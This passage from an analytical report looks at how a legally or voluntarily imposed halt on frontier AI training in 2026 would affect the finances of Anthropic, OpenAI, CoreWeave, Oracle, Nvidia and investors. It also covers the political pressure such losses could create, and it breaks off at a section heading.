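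Anthropic then sold 956.4 million shares at $83 each in its stock market debut on November 19, and raised another $26 billion privately from business partners including Google and Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Together these raised about $105 billion. The widely reported total of $107.3 billion includes shares that the founders sold for themselves. With an allowance for fees, Anthropic would have about $235 billion.

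A rough estimate of how long this would last needs three more figures:

- **Revenue** was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year.
- **Compute** costs $70.7 billion in the first year, if Anthropic buys nothing beyond what it has committed to. For later years the estimate uses $103 billion, which is what Tom's Hardware calculates the five largest deals would cost per year on average once suppliers have delivered the capacity.
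- **Everything else**, such as staff, marketing and partners' fees, costs about $31 billion a year. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.6 billion, and compute made up $9.9 billion of that. The remaining $7.7 billion, multiplied by four, gives the annual figure.

Costs would therefore be about $102 billion in the first year and $134 billion in each year after that.

| Revenue during the halt | Cash after one year | After two years | After three years |
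|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $68 billion a year | $201 billion | $135 billion | $69 billion |
| Drops at once to $34 billion a year | $167 billion | $67 billion | none; runs out after about 2 years and 8 months |
| Drops at once to zero | $133 billion | none; runs out at about the end of the year | none |

Anthropic could survive a one-year halt with no paying customers, but to survive three years it would have to keep most of its revenue or find new money. Without the share sale, it would run out of cash after about two and a half years if revenue stayed flat, and after about one year and eight months if revenue halved.

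The estimate leaves out several things that would make the money last longer. Partners' fees would fall along with revenue. Anthropic could end the SpaceX contract, which cost $1.25 billion a month when Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported it in May. It has since agreed to rent more from SpaceX. Anthropic could also draw on its bank credit and on up to $77 billion of convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Broadcom would provide up to $42 billion of those notes, to help pay the rent on chips. They carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic misses its revenue conditions, which it might well do in a halt.

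Other omissions make Anthropic's finances look stronger than they may be. The $103 billion covers only the five largest deals, and suppliers that doubted Anthropic's future might ask for deposits. Revenue could also fall quickly, since five customers provide about a quarter of it. Those customers would have more reason to leave if Anthropic paused alone, so it is more natural to assume that revenue stays at $68 billion in a general halt and drops to $34 billion in a lone one. Revenue might grow in a general halt if Anthropic could sell the freed compute to customers.

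OpenAI is harder to assess because it has not published a prospectus. In late 2025 it had cloud commitments of about $1.4 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). Sam Altman said at the time that they covered about eight years, which makes an average of $175 billion a year. OpenAI may have renegotiated some of these commitments since. In October 2026 the company told investors that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The October rate about equaled OpenAI's compute budget for 2026, before any other costs. If the old commitments still stand, OpenAI would need new investors every year of a long halt.

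### Would a legal order excuse payment?

A company that pauses voluntarily would still have to pay for its compute, because take-or-pay contracts make the customer pay even if it chooses not to use the chips. A joint pause by several developers would not change this, because their cloud providers would not be parties to the agreement to pause.

A halt required by law might excuse some payments, depending on the contract's wording. Commercial contracts often contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when something outside its control, such as a government order, prevents it from performing. But many of these clauses do not excuse missed payments. A change-of-law clause may let the parties renegotiate or end the contract when a new law makes it illegal or much more expensive to carry out.

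Even without such a clause, US courts can excuse a party from a contract if performance has become illegal or an unforeseen event has destroyed the contract's main purpose. Neither argument fits a frontier training halt well, because renting chips and paying for them would still be legal, and the developer could use them to run its existing models. The developer's case would be strongest for a cluster that both sides had understood to be only for training and that could do little else.

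When governments closed shops and restaurants in 2020, courts faced a similar question about whether tenants still owed rent. Hitz Restaurant Group, in Illinois, had a lease that excused obligations hindered by government orders. The state had banned eating in but still allowed takeout. A bankruptcy court decided the order excused part of the rent, but Hitz still owed at least 25 percent because it could have used about a quarter of the premises for takeout. A federal court in New York was stricter, ruling that the clothing chain Gap still owed the rent on a Manhattan store that pandemic restrictions had closed.

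During a halt, a developer could still use some of its machines for inference, much as a restaurant with a closed dining room could still sell takeout. Under a clause as generous as Hitz's, the developer would still owe rent on the machines it could use to serve customers, and the two sides would probably argue for months over how many machines to count.

Chip leases are likely to be stricter. Lenders usually want a "hell or high water" clause, which requires the lessee to pay whatever happens, and US commercial law already treats many business equipment leases this way once the lessee has accepted the equipment. If Anthropic's leases with the special-purpose companies work this way, a government order would not excuse it from paying rent on chips already in use.

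If a government banned the production or delivery of new training chips as well as training itself, suppliers could not deliver the chips, and a developer does not normally owe rent on equipment it never receives. Most of Anthropic's $900.9 billion bill is for future capacity, so this broader ban could cancel much more of it than a ban on training alone.

Legislators could also include payment relief in the law that imposed the halt, but this would shift the developer's losses to its cloud providers and their lenders. If the law let Anthropic stop paying rent, Anthropic could wait out a longer halt, but those companies could not wait as long. Legislators would then face pressure to end the halt from banks and pension funds instead of from Anthropic.

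### CoreWeave, Oracle and the cost of borrowing

Anthropic can wait because it has a lot of cash and little conventional debt. CoreWeave is in nearly the opposite position. It owed $46.8 billion at the end of September, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026), and its net interest expense for the quarter was $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million.

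In October 2026 investors began to doubt that CoreWeave could keep borrowing. Bonds it had sold in June at a yield of just under 10 percent fell to about 75 cents on the dollar, which pushed the yield to around 15 percent. Max Frumes of the data company 9fin called CoreWeave "the canary in the coal mine", according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*. Larry Holzenthaler, a portfolio manager at Catalyst, thought the market was overreacting after months of optimism. The yield was 14.5 percent at the end of October and above 16 percent on November 6.

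The price of insurance against a default also rose, peaking in mid-October at about 11.9 percent of the insured debt per year. To turn this price into a probability, traders usually assume that lenders would recover 40 percent of their money. The yearly default rate is then roughly the annual price divided by the share lost, 0.119 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.2. This gives a chance of default within five years of 1 − e^(−5 × 0.2), or about 63 percent. That is probably too high, because sellers of insurance charge extra for taking the risk. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at 28 percent.

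Investors were worried about inflation, high interest rates and how much CoreWeave still needed to borrow, rather than about demand for compute. The company's revenue had more than doubled in a year. Jordan Chalfin of the research firm CreditSights expected CoreWeave to use up about $80 billion of cash over three and a half years, according to Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates*. If CoreWeave borrowed all of it at 10 percent, interest would be $8 billion a year. At 15 percent it would be $12 billion, more than the company's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace.

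Yet most of that need comes from growth. In the first nine months of 2026, CoreWeave spent $23.6 billion on equipment and sites, while its operations brought in $5.6 billion of cash. If a halt led it to stop building and existing customers kept paying, it could cover its interest. But at that rate of cash flow, repaying what it owes would take longer than the six years over which it spreads the cost of its chips. Stopping construction would also break its promises to customers waiting for new capacity. So CoreWeave would probably need more time from its lenders, even if no customer defaulted.

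Oracle is larger and safer, but it has a similar weakness. The price of insuring its debt reached a record of about 2.88 percent a year in October, which by the same formula implies a default risk of about 21 percent over five years. Its bonds due in 2032 yielded 7.24 percent, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave shares fall 16%, bond yields near 15%*. Oracle depends heavily on a single developer, OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of compute from Oracle over roughly five years. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe its lenders and landlords.

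### Why negative cash flow is less alarming at the hyperscalers

The European Central Bank's (ECB) *Financial Stability Review* of November 2026 found that free cash flow had turned negative that year at most hyperscalers, according to the Swedish site Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. They had sold more than $200 billion of bonds in the US market in 2026, and at midyear they had over $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments. The ECB added that much of the debt will outlive the chips it paid for. According to Kommersant's *ЕЦБ предупредил об угрозе долгового пузыря на рынке искусственного интеллекта* (2026), the ECB cites forecasts that the cash shortfall will last until 2028.

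A halt would not necessarily make this worse, because the companies' older businesses remain very profitable and they could build less. In the latest quarter, the five largest would have had to cut capital spending by 14 percent to bring it down to what they earned from their operations. They could not immediately cut the spending that is under contract, but over a year or two they could cut total spending by much more than 14 percent.

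Hyperscalers can also still borrow. Aktiencheck reported that companies sold five AI-related bonds worth a total of $67 billion in the days after October 29, when CoreWeave's debt was already in distress. But investors are asking for more interest. The ECB found that hyperscalers' bonds had underperformed those of other companies with the same credit ratings, especially bonds with many years to run.

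Banks have lent relatively little so far, at least in Europe. By June, euro area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, and the borrowers had not yet drawn €11 billion of that, according to UA.News' *ECB warns borrowing boom for AI infrastructure poses risks to euro area*. The ECB is more worried about investment funds and non-bank lenders, which have fewer safeguards.

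### Who could wait, and for how long

The table assumes that a halt covers every developer, that existing models stay on sale and that no government offers a bailout.

| Company | Three months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they build less |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, even with no revenue | Only if it keeps most of its revenue or raises more money |
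| OpenAI | Probably | Only if investors keep funding it | Doubtful without new contracts |
| Oracle | Yes | Probably | Depends on whether OpenAI keeps paying |
| CoreWeave | Yes, if its customers pay | Only if lenders are patient | Unlikely without a restructuring |

The entries for OpenAI and Oracle are the least certain, because OpenAI's cash and current contract terms are not public. CoreWeave's three-month entry could also be too long, because lenders who expected a halt to last for years might refuse in the first week to refinance its loans.

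The companies that would run out of money first, such as CoreWeave, do not train frontier models, so their bankruptcy would not by itself restart training. The hyperscalers that do train frontier models could afford to wait the longest. Among the companies that could choose to restart, OpenAI would probably run out of money soonest. If investors lost interest, a pause that relied on OpenAI's consent would be at risk within a year or two.

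## What a halt would do to chipmakers and investors

A hyperscaler can get through a long halt by building less, but then its suppliers lose sales. A data center's owner can still rent out its machines for inference, while a chipmaker earns almost nothing from chips it has already sold. The chipmaker's income depends on this year's orders, which can collapse even when every existing chip is in use.

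### Why orders fall faster than the number of chips in use

The company that made the baker's oven is in the same position. It makes a sale when a baker opens another shop or an old oven wears out, and it hardly matters how much bread people eat in the meantime. For AI chips, the relationship is:

orders = (growth rate + replacement rate) × stock

A halt that slows growth in the number of chips in use can sharply reduce chip orders, even if that number keeps rising. Economists call this the accelerator effect. Suppose owners have 100 chips and replace 20 percent of them each year. If they also double their stock in a year, they order 100 chips for growth and 20 for replacement. If a halt cuts growth to 20 percent, they order 20 for growth and 20 for replacement, so total orders fall by two-thirds, from 120 to 40.

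| Growth of the stock in a year | Chips ordered | Stock at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 120 | 200 |
| 50 percent | 70 | 150 |
| 20 percent | 40 | 120 |
| None | 20 | 100 |
| Minus 20 percent | 0 | 80 |

Every row of the table starts from the same 100 chips. A real halt would probably follow a year of fast growth, so chip sales would fall less from one year to the next than the table shows. If the stock had just doubled to 200, growing it by 20 percent would take 80 new chips, including replacements, which is a third fewer than the year before. But the chipmaker would have been preparing to sell 240, and it may already have ordered the parts.

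The formula also assumes that all the chips are busy, but a halt would free some of them. Suppose 30 of the 100 chips were training frontier models, close to the earlier upper estimate of a third, and the other 70 were running inference. The halt idles the 30 training chips. Over the next year, demand for inference grows by 50 percent, so customers need 105 chips. Owners retire 20 old chips, have 80 left and order 25. If the training chips couldn't be used for inference, owners would have to order 49. For orders to stay at 120, demand for inference would have to nearly triple within the year.

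Moving chips from training to inference would protect data-center owners but reduce chipmakers' sales. A cloud company might accept a halt once its machines were fully used again. Nvidia would still be earning less than it had planned, so it would have a reason to want the halt to end.

### Nvidia's revenue and promises

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion, about 52 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so spending cuts at a handful of companies would quickly reduce its revenue. The remaining data-center customers, including the neoclouds, bought $47.5 billion, nearly triple the amount a year earlier, and many of these customers depend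 on borrowed money.

Nvidia has promised its suppliers $390 billion for parts and factory capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Most of the latest increase came from multiyear agreements to buy memory. Nvidia expects to pay $203 billion of the total in its fiscal year 2028, which begins on February 1, 2027.

That sum makes sense only if sales keep growing fast. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72 to 73 percent in fiscal 2028, which means that its products would cost it about 27.5 cents per dollar of sales. At that ratio, $203 billion of purchases would support about $740 billion of revenue. If sales merely stayed at the latest quarter's pace, about $463 billion a year, Nvidia would need only $127 billion of those purchases. It would have to store, resell or renegotiate the other $76 billion. (This is a rough estimate, since some of the commitments reserve capacity for later years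 and not every cost passes through them.)

Nvidia could afford a large drop in revenue. It reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter. If revenue fell by a third while margins and operating expenses stayed the same, its quarterly operating profit would fall from $77.5 billion to about $48 billion. Margins would probably shrink too, because Nvidia would be competing with its own used chips. Even so, a halt would threaten Nvidia's share price long before it threatened the company's survival.

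Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $118 billion of payments by other companies. Of this, $105 billion backs the credit of a data-center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will occupy under 20-year leases. OpenAI is the frontier developer most likely to run short of money in a long halt, so Nvidia could lose orders and have to pay on its guarantees at the same time. Nvidia has another $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds, which give Nvidia a share of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum.

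Chipmakers' sales might hold up for a while after a halt because customers are still waiting for chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in November that demand exceeded supply, and the company expects strong demand through 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*. A halt would first shorten the queue for chips, but investors would sell their shares before the queue ran out.

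### How share prices depend on future models

A share price is what investors will pay now for the profits they expect later. The simplest textbook version assumes that payouts to shareholders grow at a steady rate forever:

price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The required return is what investors want to earn per year for holding the share. If the payout is $5, the required return is 10 percent and the growth rate is 5 percent, the share is worth $5 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $100. If investors then expect growth of only 3 percent, the price drops to about $71, even though the company's profit has not yet fallen.

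A short halt does much less damage. If the payout stays flat for one year and then grows at 5 percent again, the share is worth about $95. Investors' reaction would therefore depend mainly on whether they thought a halt would delay growth or lower it for good. Interest rates also affect the share price, because they change the return investors require. Raising that return from 10 to 11 percent cuts the price to $83, even if expectations for AI stay the same.

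Much of the growth expected from companies that train frontier models would come from models that do not exist yet. Anthropic told investors that more than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Alphabet's shares rose 7.35 percent on November 30 after the investment bank Jefferies ranked its Gemini Neon model among the best frontier models, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

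The 80 percent figure may make a halt look worse than it would be. Customers move to the newest Claude because it is better than the last one, and many would presumably have kept paying for the old one if no company had sold anything better, as would be the case in a general halt. If Anthropic paused alone, however, they could leave for a rival's new model within months.

### The market and the September calls for a slowdown

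Amodei published his call for a slower pace on September 12, 2026. In the following days Invesco, a large asset manager, called the news an "air pocket" for AI shares and thought any pause might last only weeks.

Its analysts attributed growing demand for compute to better models and wider adoption. A deliberate slowdown would threaten the first. They expected investors to sell shares in hyperscalers, neoclouds and makers of networking, cooling and power equipment, and thought software companies might gain because AI would be slower to replace their products. But they thought adoption could keep demand growing for some time without better models. Existing models are already useful, and distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, would keep making similar abilities cheaper.

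Invesco also doubted that the slowdown would happen. Trump and commentators in China had dismissed the idea, and Anthropic had not changed its spending plans as far as the analysts could tell. Oracle's cloud revenue had just beaten expectations, and rents for Nvidia's H100 chips were holding up. The analysts said they would worry if growth in demand for compute wavered, which fits the formula for orders, where growth is what matters to a chipmaker.

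The broad market recovered. Nvidia reached a record value of about $5.7 trillion around the start of October (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*), and the S&P 500 set a record on October 6. This fits Invesco's forecast, but it is weak evidence of how investors would react to an actual halt, because they may not have believed that one was coming.

A change in a company's share price reflects both how likely investors think an event is and how much they think it would cost the company. If they see a 10 percent chance of a halt that would cut the company's value by 40 percent, its shares should fall by about 4 percent. The shares should fall by the same amount if investors see a 40 percent chance of a halt that would cut its value by 10 percent, so nobody can distinguish the two cases from the price alone. If nothing else important happened that day, a sudden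 fall on the day of an announcement is decent evidence that investors thought the news was bad for profits, but it doesn't show how bad a year without frontier training would be.

Investors also disagree about whether less spending would hurt. Invesco warned that a lasting slowdown in AI progress could leave more computing supply than demand, which would reduce investment. It added that the losses could spread because AI companies make up so much of the stock market. This warning seems to contradict the view of Richard Saperstein at Treasury Partners that slower spending would prolong the boom.

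Saperstein's optimism and Invesco's warning are compatible if construction slows before demand does, as Saperstein seems to have in mind. The hyperscalers would then save cash and keep their existing machines busy. In a sudden halt, training demand would probably disappear in days, while chips and buildings already under contract would keep arriving for a year or more. Invesco's warning therefore applies better to an unexpected halt than Saperstein's optimism, which suits a halt that companies had time to prepare for.

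### The fall of October and November 2026

AI shares did fall heavily that autumn for other reasons. On November 5 the S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent, its worst day since April 2025. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 percent and closed 11.9 percent below its October record, as Stanciuc reported.

The chipmakers AMD and Nvidia lost 17.3 percent and 9.3 percent, and CoreWeave lost 9.8 percent. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2 and 4 percent. The accelerator effect would produce this pattern if investors expected construction to slow, although company news may have added to AMD's loss.

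The usual explanation for the selloff was the midterm elections on November 3, in which voters backed limits on new data centers. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives who is usually optimistic about technology, told clients he now expected the growth of capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He thought companies would drop at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers they had planned in the United States, but he still expected the largest companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Chip shares had fallen by a tenth or more on fears of slower growth, even though spending was still expected to rise.

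Even this explanation has a problem, because the election results were already known on November 4, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 3 percent, its best performance after a midterm election since 1982. Investors may have needed a day to think about data centers, or they may have reacted to something else. Interest rates don't explain that day well, because the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 4.90 to 4.84 percent.

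Jensen Huang then resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, days after the board opened an investigation following reports about his personal relationships, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*. On November 17, the company announced record results and forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, more than analysts had expected. Its shares still fell 23 percent that week, Croucher reported.

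By about November 20 the S&P 500 was 11.6 percent below its October record. The chip sector, which had doubled earlier, was down 43 percent, and Nvidia was down 48 percent from its peak, according to Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site summarizing a Wall Street Journal analysis. CoreWeave had risen more than fourfold after its stock market debut but was back to roughly its debut price. Croucher put the Nasdaq's loss in the last week at 10 percent, its worst since 2020, but Fakti.bg put it at 5.3 percent.

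Investors also doubted whether AI spending would pay off. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo argued that AI had produced no financial payoff for American companies outside the technology industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Others worried about circular financing, in which a supplier such as Nvidia invests in its customers or guarantees their debts, and they use the money to buy its chips. Such sales are weaker evidence of demand, and if the customer fails, the supplier loses a buyer as well as the money it invested or guaranteed. During the sell-off, Nvidia promised to be more selective about such support.

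It is unclear how much each cause contributed. Huang's departure explains part of Nvidia's loss in mid-November, but he was still running Nvidia when AMD fell 17 percent. By late November ten-year yields were close to 5 percent and the Federal Reserve was still raising rates. Higher rates lower the value of all distant profits and do the most harm to companies that need to borrow. Ives blamed the elections, Huang's exit and the Federal Reserve, and called the selling a panic.

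Prices then recovered part of the loss. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23. On December 1 an index of chip shares rose 4.7 percent, though Nvidia was still about 34 percent below its October record, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). The S&P 500 was trading at about 17 times expected earnings, its lowest ratio since 2023.

On December 2 Nvidia fell more than 3 percent after members of Congress said Huang's testimony had not convinced them. The S&P 500 closed almost unchanged at 7,401, about 5 percent below its record, and the ten-year yield rose to 5.08 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Traders expected another interest rate increase the following week.

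### Would a weaker market make a halt easier to keep?

No industry-wide halt was in force at the time, and the AI companies did not pull back when their investors did. On December 1, with Nvidia a third below its peak, Amazon released a new AI model, and the data-center company Hut 8 announced a $7.2 billion lease with a developer of frontier models. So capital can leave the AI industry while training continues. People who want to end a halt may promise that share prices will recover once training resumes, but the autumn of 2026 is a reason to doubt that.

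If a halt followed such a slump, chipmakers would lose less. In the earlier example, a halt during a boom stops all growth and cuts orders from 120 to 20. If growth had already slowed to 20 percent, the same halt would cut orders only from 40 to 20. Chipmakers would have signed fewer contracts for parts, and investors would already have taken many of the losses. Some executives might even welcome a halt as a reason to cut budgets they had raised under pressure from rivals.

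A slump could also make companies less able to wait out a halt. A company that has lost half its market value raises less money from each share it sells, and lenders charge it higher interest. Fakti.bg described how a slump could reinforce itself, with lower share prices making construction harder to finance, which reduces orders for chips and equipment and leaves suppliers less able to invest.

Which effect is stronger depends on what caused the slump, because owners have less reason to restart training if their machines can earn money in other ways. If shares fell because businesses had stopped buying AI services, the idle machines would have few other customers, and the pressure to restart could rise. Existing data centers would be easier to rent out if the cause was voters blocking new ones, since capacity would be scarcer. Higher interest rates would also limit construction but would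 hurt owners with debts to refinance.

The 2026 decline seems to have come more from problems with financing and permits than from a lack of customers, since Nvidia still had more orders than it could fill. A halt at that point would probably have met less resistance from the hyperscalers than one at the October peak, and more from the neoclouds, which needed new loans. This judgment would have to change if AI revenue stopped growing.

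### What public shareholders can demand of Anthropic

Anthropic went public during the sell-off. Its shares briefly fell below the $83 offering price the following week but recovered to $110.76 by December 1. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares so it can see how investors receive Anthropic, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic is therefore the best available example of a frontier developer that has had to tell public investors what it might give up for safety.

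Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic had supported a pause only if several well-funded developers near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same terms. Its refusal in the prospectus to slow down alone is consistent with this. According to thezvi, however, it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints.

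Anthropic also told investors that AI might advance too fast. If its models help build their successors, new ones could arrive before the company has time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, objected that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Anthropic also argues that it will fall behind its rivals without this kind of self-improvement, so anyone who bought shares based on the prospectus was buying a company that planned to keep training.

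These statements do not oblige Anthropic to continue. Companies write risk warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a shareholder who sued over a pause would have trouble claiming that the company had never mentioned safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this legal structure.

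Public shareholders can't outvote the founders either. The seven founders hold a narrow majority of the votes through a single share owned by their own company, in which each has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust that elects most of the board, as thezvi noted. If the founders and the board agreed to pause, other shareholders could not replace them for it.

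Shareholders can still sell, which could lower the share price. A lower price would make it harder for Anthropic to keep employees whom it pays partly in shares, and the company would raise less by selling new shares. At the end of September the founders held about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options, worth roughly $188 billion at the December 1 price. A 10 percent fall would cost them almost $19 billion together. Their voting control protects their decision from other investors, but their own financial interest could still influence it.

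Things went differently at Nvidia, which has no controlling shareholder. Its board brought Huang back 11 days after he resigned, and the share price soared. The board's investigation and his willingness to return may also have influenced the decision, but the directors could see what his absence was costing. A board in that position would find a long, expensive pause harder to defend than Anthropic's would.

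If its revenue held up, Anthropic would not need new money from the stock market for about the first two years of a general halt. After that, investors could refuse to buy new shares unless training resumed, and the founders' votes could not make them buy. This could happen sooner if Anthropic paused alone. A halt that also bound its main rivals would remove the reason Anthropic has given for refusing to slow down, and its public shareholders would have no vote to stop it from joining.

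## How financial losses become political pressure

Shareholders who cannot outvote Anthropic's founders can still vote for members of Congress, pay for campaigns and complain to the White House. This pressure would matter most if the law required a halt.

### How Nvidia's losses reached the White House

In November 2026, President Trump reacted within days to losses on AI shares. Nvidia had lost $1.5 trillion in market value by November 20, after Jensen Huang resigned, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the board to take Huang back, and when it did on November 23, Nvidia regained nearly $1 trillion in a day. Pentagon officials had discussed pressuring the board with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, according to a Washington Post report cited in Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt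 problem. Washington has a bailout problem*.

Trump had other motives. Huang is a friend and ally, and Trump made up to $15 million on his holdings when the shares rebounded, Common Dreams reported. Bringing back an executive did not require a vote in Congress or expose anyone to the risks of a stronger model. Lifting a halt would be harder for both reasons.

### Household savings

Justin Wolfers, an economist at the University of Michigan, estimated that the first part of Nvidia's fall cost American households about $240 billion, or nearly $2,000 each. Common Dreams applied his rough assumption to the full $1.5 trillion and got a loss of about $1.2 trillion, or $9,200 per household.

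These averages hide big differences between households. The richest tenth own close to nine-tenths of the shares that American households hold, according to Federal Reserve data. But the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey found that 58 percent of families owned some shares, many only through retirement accounts. Nvidia made up 8 percent of the S&P 500 in October 2026, so a saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund would lose about $4,000 if Nvidia's price halved and nothing else changed.

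People who lose savings also spend less. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) estimates that Americans cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose. If a halt took $10 trillion off household portfolios, spending would fall by roughly $300 billion a year, or about 1 percent of GDP. Even people who own no shares might then lose their jobs.

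### Investment and GDP

Goldman Sachs estimates US AI investment in 2026 at $600 billion, or about 2 percent of GDP. This is the most useful figure for what a halt could put at risk. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) puts the whole AI industry at about 3.6 percent of the economy.

US GDP would fall by less than investment, because American companies import many of their chips and servers. Suppose a halt cut AI investment by a third, or $200 billion, and half of that would have gone to imports. US GDP would be about $100 billion lower, or 0.3 percent, before counting any fall in consumer spending. Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the remaining loss, so if a treaty imposed the halt, their governments might want to end it sooner than the US government did.

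The effect on growth would appear even if companies kept building at the same pace, because investment adds to GDP growth only when it rises. A president running on a strong economy would notice the effect quickly.

### Fear of a financial crisis

Circular financing could spread losses from one company to another. According to Horowitz, the International Monetary Fund in October counted 14 such deals since 2023, involving about $300 billion of equity investment, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

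Officials disagree about how much risk the AI boom poses to the financial system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the possibility of systemic risk (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). Senator Elizabeth Warren has compared AI borrowing to the period before the 2008 crisis, Townhall reported.

Officials at the Federal Reserve and the Treasury would fear a crisis most. Neither institution could repeal a halt, but both could lend money or guarantee debts, so they might rescue lenders while training remained forbidden.

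### Jobs and local taxes

The best figures on jobs come from Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. In 2024 the state legislature's audit commission estimated that the industry supported about 74,000 jobs, most of them tied to construction. A typical data center employed only about 50 people once it was running. A halt would therefore threaten many more jobs by canceling construction than by leaving finished buildings idle.

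Local taxes are a larger concern in a few places. In the five Virginia localities with mature data-center industries, the commission found that the industry provided from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. Much of this comes from a tax on the value of computers, which owners owe even if the machines are idle. A county would lose this revenue gradually, as chips aged and owners stopped replacing them.

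Governors and mayors cannot lift a national halt. They could lobby Congress to lift it, but it isn't clear that they would. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, once boasted of Amazon's plan to invest $20 billion in his state, but during the 2026 campaign he imposed strict new requirements on data-center developers, Axios reported.

### What the industry's money bought in 2026

Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and political groups funded by AI companies and investors spent far more on the 2026 elections. The two networks that spent the most had opposing goals.

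The political group Leading the Future favors light federal regulation, and its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it supported won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it supported won. At an earlier count, half of the $80 million its political committee had raised came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

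The win rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, so some contested races are more informative. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But Leading the Future also spent more than $4.1 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. He spent at least $445 million on the elections in total, though not on AI policy alone.

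Money may have more influence after an election than during it. NDTV Profit pointed out that access to lawmakers helps a determined opponent block or dilute a bill. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. These obstacles would make a halt difficult to enact, but they would also protect it once enacted, because companies seeking a repeal would face them too.

The table shows whom each kind of pressure would reach. An agreement among companies would also be legally vulnerable, because US antitrust law restricts deals in which competitors limit what they produce. Suppliers that lost sales could ask regulators to challenge the agreement.

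| Pressure | One company pauses | Companies agree to pause | National law | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and campaign money | Little effect | Antitrust regulators | Congress, president, agencies | Governments that signed |
| Layoffs and local taxes | Managers | Managers and local officials | Governors, members of Congress | National legislators |
| Household wealth | That company's board | Boards of all the companies | Congress and president | Governments of countries with many investors |
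| Lower GDP | Almost nobody | President | President and Congress | Above all the US, Taiwan and South Korea |
| Fear of a financial crisis | The company's lenders | Lenders and the Treasury | Treasury and Federal Reserve | Finance ministries and central banks |

### Olson: small groups with large stakes

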